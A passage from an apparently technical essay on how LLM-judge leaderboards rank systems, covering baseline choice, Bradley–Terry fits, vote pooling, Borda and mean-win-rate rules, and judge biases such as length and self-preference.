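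Both of those judges were already old when the study appeared in 2025. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested six newer but small judges, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 3 12B. The judges compared school texts by how easy they were to understand, and student essays by quality. Human ratings supplied the reference ranking for each set of 200 texts. If a judge's choice changed when the two texts swapped places, the pair counted as a tie.

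No judge produced a measurable share of cycles. Between 3.6% and 29% of triples violated transitivity, but in nearly all of these A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. That pattern meets the strong form and is harmless, as in the earlier example of a judge who guesses on close pairs. The harmful pattern, in which A beats B and B beats C but A only ties with C, made up at most 4.9% of triples.

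Brocai and Becker conclude that a judge's overall consistency is a poor predictor of how well it ranks. Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict after the order was swapped in only 22% of the readability pairs, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet their rankings correlated almost equally with the teachers' (0.68 and 0.69). Across twelve combinations of judge and dataset, ranking accuracy correlated strongly with consistency on pairs that were far apart (0.90) but only weakly with consistency on close pairs (0.25). Brocai and Becker concede that close pairs matter more on a leaderboard where the top systems, the ones most readers look at, are nearly equal.

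*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers, is less reassuring. It reports full cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. A judge that guessed every time would produce cycles in 25% of triples, since two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are cycles. The results may differ from Brocai and Becker's partly because they turn unstable verdicts on close pairs into ties, which cannot form part of a cycle. A judge that must always choose will produce some cycles by chance.

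*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an even higher figure, 67.96% non-transitivity for Qwen2.5-Max on AlpacaEval. It measures the share of responses that belong to at least one loop of preferences, which can be much larger than the share of inconsistent triples. Suppose a judge orders 14 responses perfectly except that it prefers the last to the first. One of the 91 comparisons is wrong and 12 of the 364 triples (3.3%) are cycles, but the measure is 100% because all 14 responses belong to a loop.

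*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) summarizes this literature as finding that intransitivity is common, varies by model and task, and gets worse with weaker judges. None of the judges above is among the strongest models of late 2026. The newer studies also test single texts or answers, so they don't show how often a change of baseline would reverse the order of two systems today.

### Twenty-two baselines on Arena-Hard

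*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) studies the choice of baseline, or "anchor". Five open-weight judges compared every pair of 22 models on the 500 technical and 250 creative writing queries in Arena-Hard-v2.0, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. From these results, the researchers ranked the models by win rate against a single baseline, using each of the 22 models as the baseline in turn.

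They compared each ranking with the same judge's full round robin and with Arena's human ranking. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Kendall's tau for some of the baselines was:

| Baseline | Against the round robin | Against Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 0.486 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 |
| Average of all 22 | 0.901 | 0.480 |

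With Gemma 3 27B as the baseline, 5 of the 231 pairs were in a different order from the round robin. With o3 there were 21. (The paper's summary of all five judges gives somewhat different extremes for DeepSeek-V3 against Arena, 0.562 and 0.371.)

Agreement with the round robin was highest for baselines in the middle of the ranking and fell toward both ends. The strongest model in the set, o3, was the worst baseline under all five judges by both measures. Results for weak models varied more. Llama 4 Maverick, which ranked low under DeepSeek-V3, scored 0.827 with that judge but 0.922 with GPT-OSS 120B. In a smaller test with 11 models on AlpacaEval, however, the worst baseline was Falcon 40B, an older and weaker model, with a tau of 0.600.

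Don-Yehiya and colleagues explain the pattern by counting informative comparisons. A prompt helps separate two systems only if their results against the baseline differ. If k of m systems beat the baseline on a prompt and the rest lose, the prompt separates k(m − k) of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs. With 21 systems, a baseline that loses to one separates 20 of the 210 pairs, while a baseline in the middle separates 110. So even the best baseline leaves about half the pairs tied on any prompt, unless the judge also grades the size of each win.

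The judges in this study graded the margin as slight or clear, and on that scale the informative share ranged from 45.5% for o3 to 61.1% for o3 Mini. The figure for o3 is too high if the evaluator uses a plain win rate, which counts slight and clear losses the same. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts don't help rank the other models by their win rates against o3.

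These shares determine how many prompts a benchmark needs. Suppose one system does better than another on 55% of the informative prompts. A one-sided sign test, which checks whether such a majority could be due to chance, needs 617 informative prompts to detect the difference 80% of the time. Getting that many takes about 1,000 prompts in total with the most informative baseline and nearly 1,400 with o3, but Arena-Hard has 750. A test that also uses the size of each win needs about 930 prompts with a typical baseline.

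The choice of baseline seemed to matter at least as much as the choice of judge. Agreement with Arena differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst baselines, depending on the judge, and by 0.18 between the best and worst judges when using full round robins. However, this comparison tends to exaggerate the baseline's relative importance, because there were 22 baselines and only five judges, and the best and worst of a larger set tend to be further apart.

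A round robin also agreed with people only slightly better than an ordinary baseline did. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the full round robin's ranking had a tau of 0.495 with Arena, compared with an average of 0.480 for single baselines, and several single baselines scored higher than the round robin. Adding opponents makes a ranking reflect the judge's preferences more accurately, but it doesn't bring those preferences closer to people's.

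The paper's practical advice depends on the purpose:

- If there is a natural baseline, such as the method that a new one is meant to replace, use it and draw no conclusions about other pairs.
- With up to three systems, compare all pairs. Three systems take three pairings per prompt, the same as comparing each with an outside baseline.
- If only some comparisons matter, run those and report their win rates.
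- For a full leaderboard, use a mid-ranked baseline, try it on a few prompts first, and publish its informative share.

By the first rule, GDPval's human baseline is the right one for testing whether a model matches a professional, but it gives weaker support for ranking models against one another. The trial run in the last rule can be small, since in the study ten prompts were enough to estimate the informative shares with a correlation above 0.86, and the strongest and weakest models consistently came out among the three worst baselines.

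"Mid-ranked" means mid-ranked among the systems under test, so an evaluator who wants to separate the leaders needs a baseline close to them. Using several baselines also helps: one chosen at random gave an average tau of 0.92 with the round robin, and adding more raised the average and reduced the spread. But this gain was smaller than the difference between using a random baseline (0.92) and using the strongest model as the baseline (0.82), so the choice of the first baseline still matters most.

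### A round robin gives the same order with or without Bradley–Terry

Evaluators who run a full round robin usually fit a Bradley–Terry model to the results. The fitted scores give the same ranking as the win rates, as Shchur and colleagues prove in an appendix to their forecasting benchmark paper.

Let Wᵢⱼ be the share of points that system i takes from system j, with half a point for a tie, and let every pair of the n systems meet equally often. Write σ(x) for 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The fit chooses the strengths β that maximise

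Σ(i<j) [ Wᵢⱼ ln σ(βᵢ − βⱼ) + Wⱼᵢ ln σ(βⱼ − βᵢ) ]

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each βᵢ is zero, which gives

Σ(k≠i) Wᵢₖ = Σ(k≠i) σ(βᵢ − βₖ)

The left side is the number of points that i earned per round, (n − 1)Wᵢ, and the right side is the number that the fitted strengths predict. Subtracting the equation for j from the equation for i gives

(n − 1)(Wᵢ − Wⱼ) = Σ(k≠i,j) [ σ(βᵢ − βₖ) − σ(βⱼ − βₖ) ] + [ σ(βᵢ − βⱼ) − σ(βⱼ − βᵢ) ]

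Because σ is increasing, every bracket on the right is positive if βᵢ > βⱼ, zero if βᵢ = βⱼ and negative if βᵢ < βⱼ. The difference in win rate therefore has the same sign as the difference in strength, so the two rankings are identical. The proof requires only equal numbers of meetings and that the fit exists, so the result holds even if the Bradley–Terry model is false.

The fit has no solution if one system wins every comparison, because a larger strength for that system always makes the results more likely, so no finite value is best. The same happens if any group of systems wins every comparison against the rest. Win rates can still be computed in these cases, and software usually makes the fit possible by adding a small penalty for extreme strengths.

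In the AlpacaEval study, a plain average of each model's win rates would therefore have given the same ranking as Xu and colleagues' Bradley–Terry model, so the better agreement with Arena came from the round robin rather than from that model. The fitted strengths are still useful for predicting how often one system will beat another.

A round robin limits the effect of an unusual result against any one opponent. Suppose a system does 10 points better against one rival than its general quality would suggest. If that rival is the baseline, the system's win rate is 10 points too high. In a round robin of 20 systems, the same result raises its win rate by about half a point (10/19). Such deviations tend to cancel if they go in different directions, but not if a whole group of opponents shares the same weakness. The ranking also depends on which systems are included, so adding one can change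 the order of the others.

The protection is expensive. On Arena-Hard, the full design took 173,250 comparisons per judge, against about 16,500 for one baseline.

### Uneven schedules

Many leaderboards use neither design. They add systems over time, collect more comparisons for some pairs than for others, and often deliberately match systems of similar strength. Matching saves data because a comparison is most informative when either side could win, but it makes the plain win rate useless for ranking the systems.

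Suppose system X has a strength of 1 and meets only system S, which has a strength of 2. System Y has a strength of 0 and meets only system T, which has a strength of −2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, X wins 1/(1 + e¹) = 27% of its comparisons and Y wins 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 88%. Y is weaker than X, but its win rate is more than three times as high. If a schedule matched every system only with opponents of equal strength, all the win rates would be 50%.

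A milder imbalance can also reverse two systems. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FiRE*, built a dataset of human comparisons between six translation systems and deliberately sampled fewer pairs that involved the weakest one, NLLB-200-1.3B. That was reasonable for their purpose, which was to test automatic judges. Used to rank the translators by plain win rate, a schedule of this kind could put the bottom two in the wrong order. Suppose the four best systems beat the fifth 90% of the time and the sixth 91% of the time, and the fifth beats the sixth 55% of the time:

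| | All pairs meet 100 times | Pairs with the sixth meet only 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate of fifth system | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| Win rate of sixth system | 16.2% | 16.2% |

The fifth system loses most of its easy comparisons, while the sixth has the same mix of opponents as before.

A Bradley–Terry fit corrects for the schedule because it compares each system's points with what it should have earned against the opponents it met. If i and k meet nᵢₖ times, the condition for the best fit becomes

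Σ(k≠i) nᵢₖWᵢₖ = Σ(k≠i) nᵢₖσ(βᵢ − βₖ)

In the translation example, the fit puts the fifth system ahead of the sixth by about 0.16 in strength, even on the uneven schedule.

The results so far don't determine the order of X and Y, because no comparison connects X and S with Y and T. Adding the same constant to the strengths of X and S would fit the data just as well. Suppose S also meets T and wins 98.2% of the time. The logit of each win rate, ln(p/(1 − p)), gives the gap between the two strengths. X is 1 below S, S is 4 above T, and Y is 2 above T. So X is 3 above T and therefore 1 above Y, which is correct.

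The correction can be no more precise than the least precise gap it uses. The standard error of an estimated gap is about 1/√(np(1 − p)), where p is the win rate and n is the number of comparisons. With 100 comparisons for each pair, the standard errors are 0.23 for X and S, 0.31 for Y and T, and 0.75 for the lopsided pair S and T. The combined standard error of the gap between X and Y is 0.84, nearly as large as the gap itself. It would have been 0.23 if X and Y had been compared directly 100 times. A schedule should therefore connect strong and weak systems through a chain of close opponents rather than a few mismatches.

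Xu and colleagues designed a schedule that does roughly this. A new model first meets a random opponent. After each round, the procedure refits the Bradley–Terry model and picks the closest-rated opponent among those the new model has not yet met. Joining a leaderboard of M models takes about log₂ M opponents. For 20 models, the procedure needs 65 pairings per prompt instead of the 190 in a full round robin, and the two schedules agreed with Arena to almost the same degree. GDPval-AA follows the same logic in favoring opponents with similar ratings.

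### What the fit recovers when the model is wrong

The correction depends on the Bradley–Terry model because the fit has to infer how systems would do against opponents they seldom or never met. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what happens when the model is false. With unlimited data, the fit minimises

Σ(i<j) wᵢⱼ D(pᵢⱼ ‖ σ(βᵢ − βⱼ))

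where wᵢⱼ is the share of all comparisons that involve the pair i and j, and pᵢⱼ is the true chance that i wins. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability approximates another:

D(p ‖ q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If the Bradley–Terry model is true, some set of strengths makes every divergence zero, so the fit recovers the true win probability for every pair that met, whatever the weights. Otherwise, no set of strengths fits every pair, and the fit trades accuracy on rare pairs for accuracy on common ones. The ranking then depends partly on how often the schedule matched each pair.

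The system that wins 51% against both of its rivals shows how far this can go. The true chances are the same in every row below, and there is no sampling error:

| Meetings of A–B, A–C and B–C | Strength of A | Strength of B | Strength of C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 0.78 | 1.47 | 0 | B |
| 0, 100, 100 | 0.04 | 4.60 | 0 | B |
| 100, 0, 100 | 4.64 | 4.60 | 0 | A |
| 2,400, 100, 100 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 | A and B tied |

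The first row is a round robin, and the second is a baseline design with C as the baseline. In the third row, A never meets C, so the fit implies that A would beat C about as often as B does, which is badly wrong but happens to give the right order. The last row is the point where the ranking changes. If A and B meet m times as often as each of the other pairs, equal strengths β for A and B must satisfy both 0.51m + 0.51 = 0.5m + σ(β) and 0.49m + 0.99 = 0.5m + σ(β). Subtracting gives 0.02m = 0.48, so m = 24. A leads when m is larger than this, and B leads when it is smaller.

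Matching systems by rating therefore saves data, and it also makes the order of two systems with similar ratings depend more on their direct comparisons and less on how each does against distant opponents. This helps when the direct comparisons are the better evidence of quality, as they are here, but hurts when the judge's verdicts on close pairs reflect something else, such as length or style.

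If every pair has met often enough, an evaluator can remove the effect of the schedule by giving each pair the same total weight in the fit, however many comparisons it has. This restores the conditions of the equivalence proof, so the ranking matches the one a round robin would give. It also adds noise, because a pair with 20 comparisons then counts as much as a pair with 2,000. Reweighting cannot help with pairs that have never met, and the ranking then depends on the model's predictions for those pairs.

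## Combining tasks and voters that disagree

Most leaderboards pool results from many tasks or voters into one ranking. Even when each task or voter gives a consistent ranking of the systems, the pooled results may not form one.

### How pooling creates a cycle

Suppose three equally large groups of voters compare three systems, and nobody makes an error. The first group ranks them A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B.

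| | First group picks | Second group picks | Third group picks | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | B | A | A wins 67% |
| B against C | B | B | C | B wins 67% |
| C against A | A | C | C | C wins 67% |

No single score can reproduce these majorities, because it would have to put A above B, B above C and C above A. All three systems have a win rate of 50%. A Bradley–Terry fit gives them equal strengths and predicts 50% for every pair, although one system in each pair wins 67% of the time. The earlier cycle of three systems on three prompts has the same cause, with prompts in place of voters.

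These three rankings produce a cycle whenever each group has less than half of the voters, even if the groups are unequal. If the groups make up 40%, 35% and 25%, A beats B 65% of the time, B beats C 75% and C beats A 60%. B then has the highest win rate, with 55% against 52.5% for A and 42.5% for C, even though most voters prefer A to B.

### A third system can decide which of two leads

Many benchmarks combine tasks through a *mean win rate*. On each task, the evaluator computes the share of the other systems that a system beats, and then averages these shares over tasks. Suppose the order is A, B, C on three tasks and B, C, A on two:

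| | Win rate on the three tasks | Win rate on the two tasks | Mean win rate | Mean win rate without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 50% | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| C | 0% | 50% | 20% | – |

A leads B by 60% to 40% without C, but adding C puts B ahead by 70% to 60%, although no result between A and B has changed. B gains more from C because it beats C on all five tasks, while A beats C on only three. A developer could exploit this by submitting weaker versions of B. With nine versions that perform like C, B's mean win rate would be 94% and A's would still be 60%.

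The mean win rate is a rescaled *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives each candidate n − 1 points for first place among n candidates, n − 2 for second and so on down to 0 for last. Without ties, a system's points on a task equal the number of systems it beats. Here A has 6 points, B 7 and C 2, and dividing by the maximum of 10 gives their mean win rates. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, name MTEB, a text-embedding benchmark, as a leaderboard that uses the Borda count directly.

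The reversal violates *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires the combined order of A and B to depend only on how each task or voter orders A and B. Deciding each pair by majority meets this condition but can produce a cycle. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that if a rule turns any collection of rankings of three or more candidates into a single ranking, preserves unanimous preferences and satisfies independence, it always copies the same voter's ranking.

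A defender of the Borda count could reply that C is relevant because it shows that A sometimes comes last while B never does. This is a fair point if C is an independent system with its own strengths, but if C is a weaker copy of B, its place between B and A is little evidence of how far apart they are.

### HELM's change from win rates to mean scores

HELM, a set of language model benchmarks from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, first used the mean win rate because its tasks had different metrics. According to Gordienko and colleagues, the HELM Capabilities leaderboard switched to mean scores in 2025 because the win rate depended on which models were listed and was sensitive to small differences in task scores.

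Later leaderboards, such as HELM Long Context (Stanford CRFM, 2025) and *HELM Arabic* (Stanford CRFM, 2025), also report a mean score for each model. HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026 and will add no new evaluations to its leaderboards, according to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*. The mean win rate is still used elsewhere, for example in fev-bench.

The Long Context results make it possible to compare the two methods on real data. They cover eleven models on five tests with very long inputs. The win rates below come from converting the published scores, with half credit for ties:

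| Model | Mean score | Mean win rate among all eleven |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 65% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 70% |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 72% |

GPT-4.1 is first on both measures, but GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick swap second and fifth place between the two measures. The results also contain a reversal like the one in the five-task example. GPT-4.1 mini beats Palmyra X5 on three of the five tests, so its win rate would lead 60% to 40% if only those two models were listed. With all eleven models listed, Palmyra X5 leads 67% to 65%.

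Very small differences affect these win rates. On the summarization test, Maverick scored 0.161 and GPT-4.1 mini 0.160. Reversing that result would lower Maverick's win rate by two points and raise GPT-4.1 mini's by two. With only 100 inputs per test, a difference of 0.001 is almost certainly noise.

The mean also has a problem, because tests with wider score ranges have more influence on it. Summarization scores run only from 0.110 to 0.176, because the metric (ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary) rarely gives high values. Scores on one of the question-answering tests run from 0.35 to 0.70, a range about five times as wide. Llama 4 Scout ranks eighth by mean score despite having the best summarization score.

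### Averaging scores on different scales

A mean score cannot produce a cycle, and it satisfies independence because the order of two systems depends only on their own scores. Arrow's theorem does not apply to it because it uses the size of each difference as well as the rankings. But those sizes have to be comparable across tasks.

*What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with three systems and six tasks on which lower scores are better. The totals are 16.72 for A, 19.61 for B and 20.23 for C, so A comes first. This lead comes from the third task, where the scores are 10, 13 and 15. If the evaluator recorded that task in units ten times as large, the scores would be 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5, the totals would be 7.72, 7.91 and 6.73, and C would come first. The Borda count gives the order C, B, A with either unit.

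Rescaling every task to a common range only partly solves this. Colombo and colleagues object that it ignores how hard each task is and that some metrics have no upper limit. If the evaluator divides by the spread of the listed systems' scores, the ranking again depends on which systems are listed. Averaging logarithms works better when all scores are positive and measured from a true zero, as many forecasting errors are. Changing a task's units then adds the same constant to every system's logarithm on that task, so the order stays the same. The evaluator still has to accept that halving the error counts equally on every task.

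Colombo and colleagues recommend the Kemeny consensus, the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise results across tasks. Because it is slow to compute, they use the Borda count as an approximation. The two can disagree about the winner. In the five-task example, the Borda count puts B first, but the Kemeny consensus puts A first because the ranking A, B, C agrees with 11 of the 15 pairwise results and B, A, C agrees with 10.

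The Kemeny consensus can also depend on which candidates are included. For the groups of 40%, 35% and 25%, the consensus is A, B, C. If B withdraws, C beats A by 60% to 40%, so the consensus becomes C, A.

### Training a model for particular tasks

Developers can also raise a model's rank by training it on a benchmark's own tasks. Under each of four rules, Gordienko and colleagues found the smallest set of tasks on which perfect scores would put each model first if nothing else changed.

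They applied this to 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and to 4,507 models on 24 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning test. The median numbers of tasks were:

| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

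A simple example shows why the mean win rate is hard to raise. Suppose a model beats half the field on every task, while the leader beats 90% of it. If training gives the model perfect scores that beat the whole field on a share f of the tasks, its mean win rate rises to 50% + 50% × f, so it needs about 80% of the tasks to catch up. If the same model starts with a score of 60 on every task and the leader averages 80, each perfect score adds 40 points on that task, so half the tasks are enough to match the leader's mean score.

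However, assuming perfect scores makes the mean look more vulnerable to training on test data. Beating the best rival on a task by a wider margin raises a model's mean score but not its win rate. If training raised the model's score only to 82 on each task, and that was just enough to come first, the model would need to train on 91% of the tasks to match the leader's mean, more than it would need to match the leader's win rate. Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that leaked test data may improve scores only partially and can harm performance elsewhere.

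The mean win rate also has a smaller advantage among the models nearest the top, where cheating would matter most. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.49% of models could reach first place with five tasks or fewer under the mean win rate, compared with 0.98% under the mean score and 0.33% under pairwise majority.

The study also proves that finding the smallest set of tasks under the mean win rate is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. That difficulty offers little protection in practice, because Gordienko and colleagues solved the problem exactly for both benchmarks with standard software.

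A mean win rate is hard to change through this kind of training, but a real improvement on a few tasks also has little effect on it. The calculation assumes a fixed list of models, but a developer who could not train on 22 of 24 tasks might still change the order by submitting a few well-chosen model variants.

### Fitting one score to many voters

Voters usually give no scores to average, so evaluators often fit one Bradley–Terry model to all the votes. Outside AI evaluation, one project asked online workers which of two patients should receive a kidney, pooled their answers in the same way, and used the fitted scores to help prioritize patients.

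Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, discuss this case and test pooled fits against four conditions from economics and voting theory. The results hold for the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models and many others like them:

- *Pareto efficiency* holds. If a beats b more often than it loses, and has more wins and fewer losses than b against every third option, the fit does not place b above a.
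- *Monotonicity* holds. An extra win for a over b never lowers a, or raises b, relative to any other option.
- *Pairwise majority consistency* fails. Even if the majorities form a clear ranking, the fit can give a different one.
- *Separability* fails. Two sets of votes can each place a above c while the combined set places c above a.

Pareto efficiency preserves unanimous preferences. If every voter favours a over b and each voter's choices follow a model of this type, the pooled fit will also rank a above b, given enough votes spread evenly over the pairs. Monotonicity does not fix the order of options outside the pair that gains votes. In one of the paper's simulations, adding wins for b over c swapped the positions of a and d.

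The failure on majorities is the reversal already seen with chances of 51%, 51% and 99%. To measure how often it happens, Noothigattu and colleagues drew three majorities at random, each uniformly between 50% and 100%, in cases where they formed a clear ranking. The Bradley–Terry fit gave a different ranking 16.6% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons, the fit ranks by win rate, which swaps the first two options in a twelfth of cases and the last two in another twelfth, so the exact share is one in six. Real majorities may not be spread so evenly, so the rate on a leaderboard could be higher or lower.

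In the paper's example of the separability failure, A beats C by 6 to 4 in both sets of votes. C also beats B by 100 to 1 in the first set, and B beats A by 100 to 1 in the second. Each set on its own ranks A above C, but the fit to the combined votes ranks them C, B, A because those votes strongly favour C over B and B over A.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, this failure can occur only if some pairs meet more often than others within a set. If every pair meets equally often within each set, a system's pooled win rate is a weighted average of its win rates in the two sets, so a system that leads another in both sets also leads in the pool. The Bradley–Terry fit then ranks the systems in the same order as their pooled win rates.

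With evenly sampled pairs, fitting one Bradley–Terry score to all voters therefore ranks the options by Borda count. This is a case of the result mentioned earlier from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), with the voter's identity as the unobserved context. As with prompts, the ranking does not depend on how strong each preference is, so a majority with mild preferences can outweigh a minority with much stronger ones.

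Evaluators can instead fit a separate model to each voter and combine the resulting rankings. A food-donation project described by Noothigattu and colleagues did this with the Borda count. This method can give each person equal weight however many comparisons they made, but it needs enough votes from each person to fit a model.

### Languages and tasks on Arena

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, looked for disagreement between groups of votes from Arena. Their data contained 89,193 votes for a winner and 19,375 ties, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They fitted one Bradley–Terry ranking to all the votes and 388 others to groups of votes that shared a language, language family, task or combination of these. They left out groups with fewer than 50 votes.

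Dividing the votes by language changed the rankings a lot, while dividing them by task alone changed them little. The top five models overall moved by an average of 5 to 14 places in the language-family rankings. Grok-4, one of those five, came last of the 52 models for Afro-Asiatic languages. Moondra and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking hides groups with consistent but conflicting preferences.

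That conclusion is plausible, but several of their figures are weaker evidence than they seem. They report that 72% of the votes that pick a winner cancel out, each offset by an opposite vote on the same pair. (The abstract says nearly two-thirds.) If voters pick one model 64% of the time and the other 36%, 72% of the votes cancel, even if all the voters have the same tastes and are merely inconsistent.

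They also report that five rankings together "cover" 96% of the votes, while the overall ranking covers 21%. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the actual winner a high enough chance of winning, and the five rankings cover a vote if at least one of them does. Two exactly opposite rankings with large gaps between models would cover every vote, even if people voted at random.

The group rankings also have the advantage of predicting the same votes that Moondra and colleagues used to fit them. A model with a separate strength for each of up to 52 competitors can match 50 votes closely by chance. Some groups have very little data. In the paper's example from Italian creative writing, the fit places four models in a single order, although the only votes among them compare the first with the last and the second with the third.

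Even a real difference between languages would not show that voters have different tastes, because a model may write worse Arabic than English. Each response could still have one base score, and the order of the systems would depend on how much weight each language receives. On Arena, that weight depends on who votes.

### Several orderings within one judge

A single judge can also behave like a group of voters. Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight language models to compare every pair of items in four sets of 50: US cities by population, isotopes by half-life, jokes by how funny they are, and people in a moral dilemma by who should be sacrificed. The researchers used four wordings of each question and presented each pair in both orders.

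Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models. Each comparison uses one of several orderings, chosen at random, and the strengths in that ordering set each item's chance of winning. The mixture also allows for some purely random answers. To check that the extra orderings did more than fit noise, they held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted their results.

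The mixture predicted the held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering in most cases. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and cities. Yet for cities, the fit found the equivalent of more than two orderings in four of the seven models, so a count above one does not by itself show that the extra orderings are useful.

Some of the orderings reflect mistakes about particular items. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third of the 50 cities in two orderings with a combined weight of 41%, but forty-first in its main ordering. Others seem to reflect differences in values. In human answers to the moral dilemmas, an ordering that protects children and pregnant women had a weight of 59%, and one that protects doctors and executives had 26%. Chawla and colleagues caution that correlated errors across comparisons could produce the same patterns as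 a mixture.

A similar test would suit leaderboards with many kinds of voters. For example, an evaluator could fit a ranking to the votes in each language and check whether it predicts held-out votes in that language better than the pooled ranking does. If it does, the evaluator should publish the rankings separately or choose the weight of each language deliberately.

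## Errors that favour some systems: when the judge changes the order

Errors that favour particular systems are harder to deal with than random ones, because extra comparisons only make the wrong order look more certain.

### Equal and unequal error rates

Suppose every system meets the same baseline and no comparison ends in a tie. Let w be a system's true win rate, α the share of its losses that the judge reports as wins, and β the share of its wins that the judge reports as losses. The reported win rate is then

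r = (1 − β)w + α(1 − w) = α + (1 − α − β)w

If α and β are the same for every system and add up to less than 1, r increases linearly with w, and the reported order is correct. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, for example, true win rates of 30%, 50% and 90% are reported as 48%, 60% and 84%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that such a judge overstates win rates below α/(α + β), here 75%, and understates those above it. If α and β add up to 1, all systems get the same reported rate, and if they add up to more than 1, the order is reversed.

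When α and β differ between systems, the judge can reverse the order:

| | True win rate | α | β | Reported win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.55 = 48.5% |
| B | 50% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 55.0% |

The judge is right about 85% of the time for both systems, so its overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. The order changes because the judge's errors lower A's win rate by 6.5 points and raise B's by 5 points. Since 1 − α − β is 0.7 for both, A's true lead of 5 points shrinks to 3.5, and B's 10-point advantage in α outweighs it. If A's true win rate were 70%, its measured win rate would be 59% and A would still lead.

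Error rates can differ between systems even if the judge has no favourites, because judges err more on close comparisons. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had judges compare six answers to each of 650 questions, showing every pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 7.2% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and on 25.0% when one model had written all six. A system with narrow wins and heavy losses therefore tends to have a high β and a low α, which lowers its reported win rate. These margins also lower its mean score, so these errors can bring the ranking closer to the order of the means.

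### Length and style

Many judges prefer longer answers, but longer answers are often more complete, so it is hard to tell how much of the preference is an error.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. Answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places better on average, after adjusting for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and its position in the list. Moving up one place means beating one more of the seven other answers, so 1.31 places is a difference of about 19 percentage points in win rate. Some of that difference may be because the longer answers were better.

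Comparing judges with people removes part of this ambiguity. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, found that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 points more than human annotators did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them by 1.9 points less. When the annotators called a tie but the judge chose a winner, it chose the longer response 68.7% of the time.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) instead paired 50 responses with expanded versions that contained more words but no new facts. Claude slightly preferred the shorter versions, and in a separate test it chose a complete answer over a truncated one 96% of the time. At least one judge can therefore favour complete answers without rewarding padding.

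Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no length bias in 21 judges. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons with human verdicts, the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict never exceeded 0.011. This is surprisingly low, because even an unbiased judge should show some correlation if longer answers are better on average. The figure may partly reflect how the study computed it. The other measurements suggest that the bias is real but varies a lot between judges, so an evaluator can't infer its size from a study of a different judge.

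### A judge's own outputs

Ansari and colleagues also measured self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour answers that the same model wrote. For each answer, they took the average rank given by the seven other judges and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. Both ranks refer to the same answer, so writing well does not by itself raise a model's self-preference score.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average, or about 17 points of win rate. Converting the published ranks into win rates gives these figures for four of the models:

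| Model | Win rate with itself as judge | Win rate with the other seven as judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99% | 86% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 19% | 14% |

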